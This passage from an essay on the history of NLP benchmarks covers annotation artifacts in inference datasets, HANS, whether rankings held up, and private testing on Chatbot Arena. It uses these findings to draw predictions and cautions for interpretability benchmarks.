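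Bernard Koch and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that machine-learning researchers were concentrating on fewer datasets, and that a dozen institutions had produced the datasets behind about half of the usage they counted. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* to treating a handful of influential benchmarks as measures of general ability. They argue that these benchmarks have a problem of construct validity, meaning they may not measure what people think they measure.

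Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) describes how models soon approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks in GLUE, a popular language benchmark from 2018. When the organisers collected tasks for a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019, they had to reject most of the submissions because BERT already matched a majority vote of human workers. Models had effectively saturated the remaining eight tasks by 2021, but they had not solved language understanding, since experts could still easily find simple sentences that the top models got wrong.

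Computer hardware had a similar problem in the 1980s. John Mashey recalled at the workshop that some companies wrote compilers that recognised popular benchmark programs and gave them special treatment. In 1988 four rival companies founded the SPEC benchmarking group, whose rules came to cover choosing tests, validating results, and retiring obsolete tests.

### How models passed a reasoning test by other means

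The best-studied failure of an NLP benchmark concerns natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). Researchers saw this as a basic test of understanding and thought other tasks, such as question answering, could be reduced to it.

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018). Each worker received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of three labels. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men, one worker wrote that there are at least three people (entailment), that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she is not taking money for any of them (contradiction).

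Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The correct label depends on the premise, so without it the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI.

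The workers had habits that revealed the labels. To write a contradiction quickly, they added words such as "nobody" or "never", or said that the people in the premise were sleeping. Entailed sentences used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones added a reason or a detail. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, so length was also a clue. Some habits may have come from the organisers' written instructions, which included an example with "animals", "outdoors" and a dog running "to catch a stick".

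Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into examples that the simple classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"), and retested three leading systems of the time.

| System | SNLI, all examples | SNLI, hard examples | MultiNLI, all examples | MultiNLI, hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 64.1% |

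The MultiNLI columns use test examples from the same kinds of text as the training data. The same systems scored between 92% and 94% on the easy SNLI examples, so the headline figures overstated how well they could compare two sentences. But on the hard examples, the clues in the hypothesis are misleading. A system that used only those clues would get nearly all of the hard examples wrong, and these systems got most of them right, so they had learned some inference as well as the shortcuts.

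Removing the easy examples would not fix the dataset. If an organiser deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed sentences, and a model can learn to rule out contradiction whenever "no" appears.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that use both sentences. They suspected that models assumed a premise implies any hypothesis made from its own words. This works for "the judge was paid by the actor" and "the actor paid the judge", but fails for "the actor was paid by the judge" and the same hypothesis. Two narrower versions of the rule apply when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or a complete grammatical unit within it. The MultiNLI training data would have encouraged all three:

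| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is … | Examples that fit | Examples that don't | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 exceptions to the broadest rule are weak evidence against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the rule and learn a separate one for negation.

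The HANS test set checks whether a model relies on shortcuts. For each shortcut, it has five sentence templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template. Its verbs were common in the training data, so that a model could not fail merely because it had never seen a construction. The four models tested on HANS, including BERT, were trained on MultiNLI and scored well on its own test.

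All four models were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, most of their scores were below 10%, where guessing would get 50%. BERT scored 0% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge". Other researchers had found that BERT represents grammatical structure well enough to match verbs with their subjects. So BERT probably had the information it needed but had not learned to use it from its training on MultiNLI.

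This is causal Goodhart, because learning the workers' habits raised the score without improving inference. Nobody had to cheat, since models learned the shortcuts in ordinary training. Researchers exposed the problem with a weak baseline and a few templates, as Adebayo and colleagues had used random weights to expose problems with saliency maps. They also depended on the leaderboard, since a fixed public dataset that everyone has trained on is easy to audit. McCoy and colleagues found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe. That may teach a model better grammar, but it also means HANS is no longer an independent test.

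### Whether the rankings held up

An inflated score does less harm if the better system still scores higher. The strongest evidence that it usually does comes from image recognition, where researchers had reused the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models stayed largely the same, and a gain on the old test meant a somewhat larger gain on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images rather than years of tuning to the old test.

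Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make predictions from data. Competitors can repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, while their scores on another part stay hidden until the end. The scores on the two parts mostly agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

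In 2020 John Miller and colleagues wrote new questions for SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and also found no evidence that years of reuse had inflated the scores. Scores fell more when the kind of text changed, by an average of 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. *ImageNot* (2024), by Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt, introduced an image dataset as large as ImageNet but very different in content. The main model designs from ImageNet's history, when trained on this dataset, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

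Even the flawed inference data fits this pattern. In the first table, the three systems rank in the same order on the hard examples as on all examples, with wider gaps between them. DIIN leads DAM by 5.0 points on all of MultiNLI and by 8.3 on its hard part. The table covers only three systems, and the hard examples are part of the full test, so the two columns are not independent. BERT, the strongest of the four models on MultiNLI, also did less badly than the others on two of the three HANS shortcuts.

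Leaderboards have therefore been more reliable for identifying the stronger of two systems than for measuring a field's progress, which fits the earlier calculation for noisy scores. However, all of these studies retested systems on the same task, so they don't show that the best-ranked system is best on something the task leaves out, such as cost.

### Private tries on Chatbot Arena

The record is worse when some competitors can see more than others. Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, became the best-known ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with a statistical model in which the chance that model A beats model B is

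1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high by luck. This is regressional Goodhart, and the company that can test the most versions gains the most from it. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the benefit from choosing the best was real.

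Companies with popular models also received more data. Google and OpenAI got an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this gain as the model fitting the Arena instead of improving in general, a danger that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also describes. Part of the gain may still be useful, because Arena prompts come from real people.

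Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, as they disclose. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. The Arena's organisers disputed parts of the analysis. The paper's main recommendation is that every submitted version should have a permanent public score. This would remove the advantage of private tries, whichever side is right about its size.

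### Predictions for interpretability

If interpretability benchmarks work like those in NLP, each of these findings should have a counterpart by now.

| Finding about earlier leaderboards | Prediction for interpretability benchmarks | Observed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental clues let systems skip the skill under test (Gururangan and colleagues; McCoy and colleagues) | A crude baseline does nearly as well as the interpretability method | Yes, in several cases. Deleting gendered words matched SHIFT, and a text search found one of the revealing documents in the auditing game |
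| Rankings leave out cost and robustness (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky) | Winners do worse on whatever the score omits | Yes, for steering. Methods that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage elsewhere |
| Data and computing power win (Rogers) | Top entries learn from more labels and train more parameters | Yes on AxBench. On MIB, a leading entry averaged existing methods |
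| Tests saturate (Bowman and Dahl) | Good methods bunch together at the top | Yes, for some tasks, including IOI circuits and the detection of harmful requests |
| A few datasets dominate (Koch and colleagues) | Conclusions rest on a few models and behaviours | Probably. GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 and the IOI task recur, but a proper count is lacking |
| Private tries inflate scores (Singh and colleagues) | Published scores are the best of many attempts | Easy to do with such noisy scores, but no documented case |
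| Rankings survive new tests of the same task (Recht and colleagues) | A method that leads on one test leads on the next | Mixed. Steering methods kept their order under stricter standards of fluency, but a circuit method that excelled on IOI fell behind on multiple-choice questions |

The first four rows fit, but this is weaker support than it seems because most of the critics' predictions are easy to satisfy. A single example counts as a success, and nobody reports the benchmarks on which a crude baseline failed. The last row is a harder test, and interpretability looks least like image recognition there. The steering comparison in that row changed the scoring of one task, while the circuit comparison changed both the task and the model, a larger change than a new sample of images.

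### Where the comparison breaks down

In much of NLP, the test is close to the goal. People who want speech transcribed want few wrong words, so word error rate measures nearly what they want. An interpretability benchmark usually serves a further goal beyond the task it scores. Researchers steer a model towards a concept partly to find out whether they understand how the model represents it, but a steering score may improve for reasons unrelated to that understanding.

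Natural language inference falls between the two. Few people need a program that labels pairs of sentences. Researchers cared about the labels as evidence of understanding, and clues in the data badly undermined that evidence. NLP's closest parallel to interpretability is therefore more worrying than its successes in speech. It also suggests asking first whether anyone would want the task done if it revealed nothing about the model. People would want a cyberattack detector anyway, so a task metric for it can fail only in the ordinary ways, whereas the IOI task is valuable only for what people learn from it.

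The size of the tests is another difference. Suppose two methods take the same test of n items, and exactly one of them is right on a share q of the items. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about √(q/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, it must be about 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest difference that researchers can reliably detect is

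d ≈ 2.8 × √(q/n).

With q = 20%, the results are:

| Items in the test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.0 points |
| 500 (the concepts in an AxBench set) | 5.6 points |
| 100 (the honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 12.5 points |
| 16 (the InterpBench networks in one comparison) | 31 points |

These figures assume that each item is simply right or wrong, and finer scoring can separate methods better. Still, an NLP leaderboard with thousands of examples could distinguish systems that would tie on interpretability tests. The problem worsens as methods improve. Bowman and Dahl say that going from 80% to 81% and from 98% to 98.1% are the same relative improvement, since both remove a twentieth of the errors, but that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many examples. The formula gives a factor nearer ten if the two systems' rate of disagreement falls in proportion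 to their errors. Neither increase is feasible when each test item is a model that takes months to build.

Interpretability benchmarks also have weaker ground truth than NLP benchmarks, although NLP's was never perfect. Bowman and Dahl cite findings that 20% of examples in several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous, and that 36% of the short answers people gave in a question-answering dataset differed significantly from the majority answer. But people can at least read two English sentences and argue about whether one implies the other. When a circuit disagrees with an answer key, nobody can tell by reading which is right, so organisers plant the answer in an artificial network or ask a language model to judge. These judges may be unstable, since prompting's score on AxBench varied widely between runs.

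Interpretability researchers also tend to write their own test items. Bowman and Dahl warn against this for broad benchmarks, because experts choose phenomena they already study and know to be important. Crowd workers caused different problems, but they had no stake in any system. Bowman and Dahl also warn against keeping only the examples that an existing system fails, because a new system can then do well by making different mistakes instead of fewer. The same risk applies to Fabien Roger's suggestion to value auditing tools that succeed where every other tool fails. A tool may succeed on a model where the others fail and still fail on many that older tools handle easily. The solution is to keep the easy models in the test.

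MIB's circuit track attracted three teams in 2025, while the Arena's records cover 42 providers and 243 models. With as few competitors as MIB has, researchers are less likely to overfit a hidden test through repeated submissions. But fewer outsiders have a reason to check the benchmark, and outsiders did much of the useful work in NLP. An interpretability benchmark could contain a flaw as simple as the crowd workers' "nobody" and "never" for years without anyone looking for it.

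### Whether leaderboards advanced the understanding of language

Defenders of leaderboards have a good case if understanding includes what machines can do. Systems that transcribe speech and translate text work, and Liberman gives the common task method much of the credit. Examining a leaderboard's failures also led to unplanned findings about people and models. To explain why models did so well on inference, researchers had to work out how crowd workers invent sentences and which grammatical rules a model will ignore when its training data lets it.

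The case is weaker if understanding means a better theory of human language. Sparck Jones (1999), in *How much has information technology contributed to linguistics?*, considered the influence of computing generally, when shared evaluations were about a decade old. She thought computers had much to offer linguists through formal models and the analysis of large bodies of text, but concluded that they had so far influenced linguistics rather little, because most of the work served practical systems.

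Church, who had helped to lead the turn towards data in the 1990s, later had doubts about how complete it had become. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011), he recalls that he and his colleagues only wanted "a seat at the table". In 1993 they set up a small workshop for data-driven work, which grew into one of the field's main conferences. In 2021 Dave Ferrucci, who had led the IBM team that built the quiz-playing system Watson, argued at the benchmarking workshop that the field had perhaps not defined language comprehension rigorously enough. He thought the existing tests might be too weak to drive the right results.

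This history is the best evidence from any field for the fear that tests crowd out explanation, and it fits Ngo's objection to "numbers-go-up" science. An important difference from interpretability is that linguists kept studying language in their own departments, with their own journals and standards, while engineers competed on error rates. Explanatory work could therefore continue even if NLP lost interest in it. Interpretability has no such neighbouring field, since its own purpose is to explain networks. The same degree of displacement would therefore harm interpretability more than it harmed the study of language.
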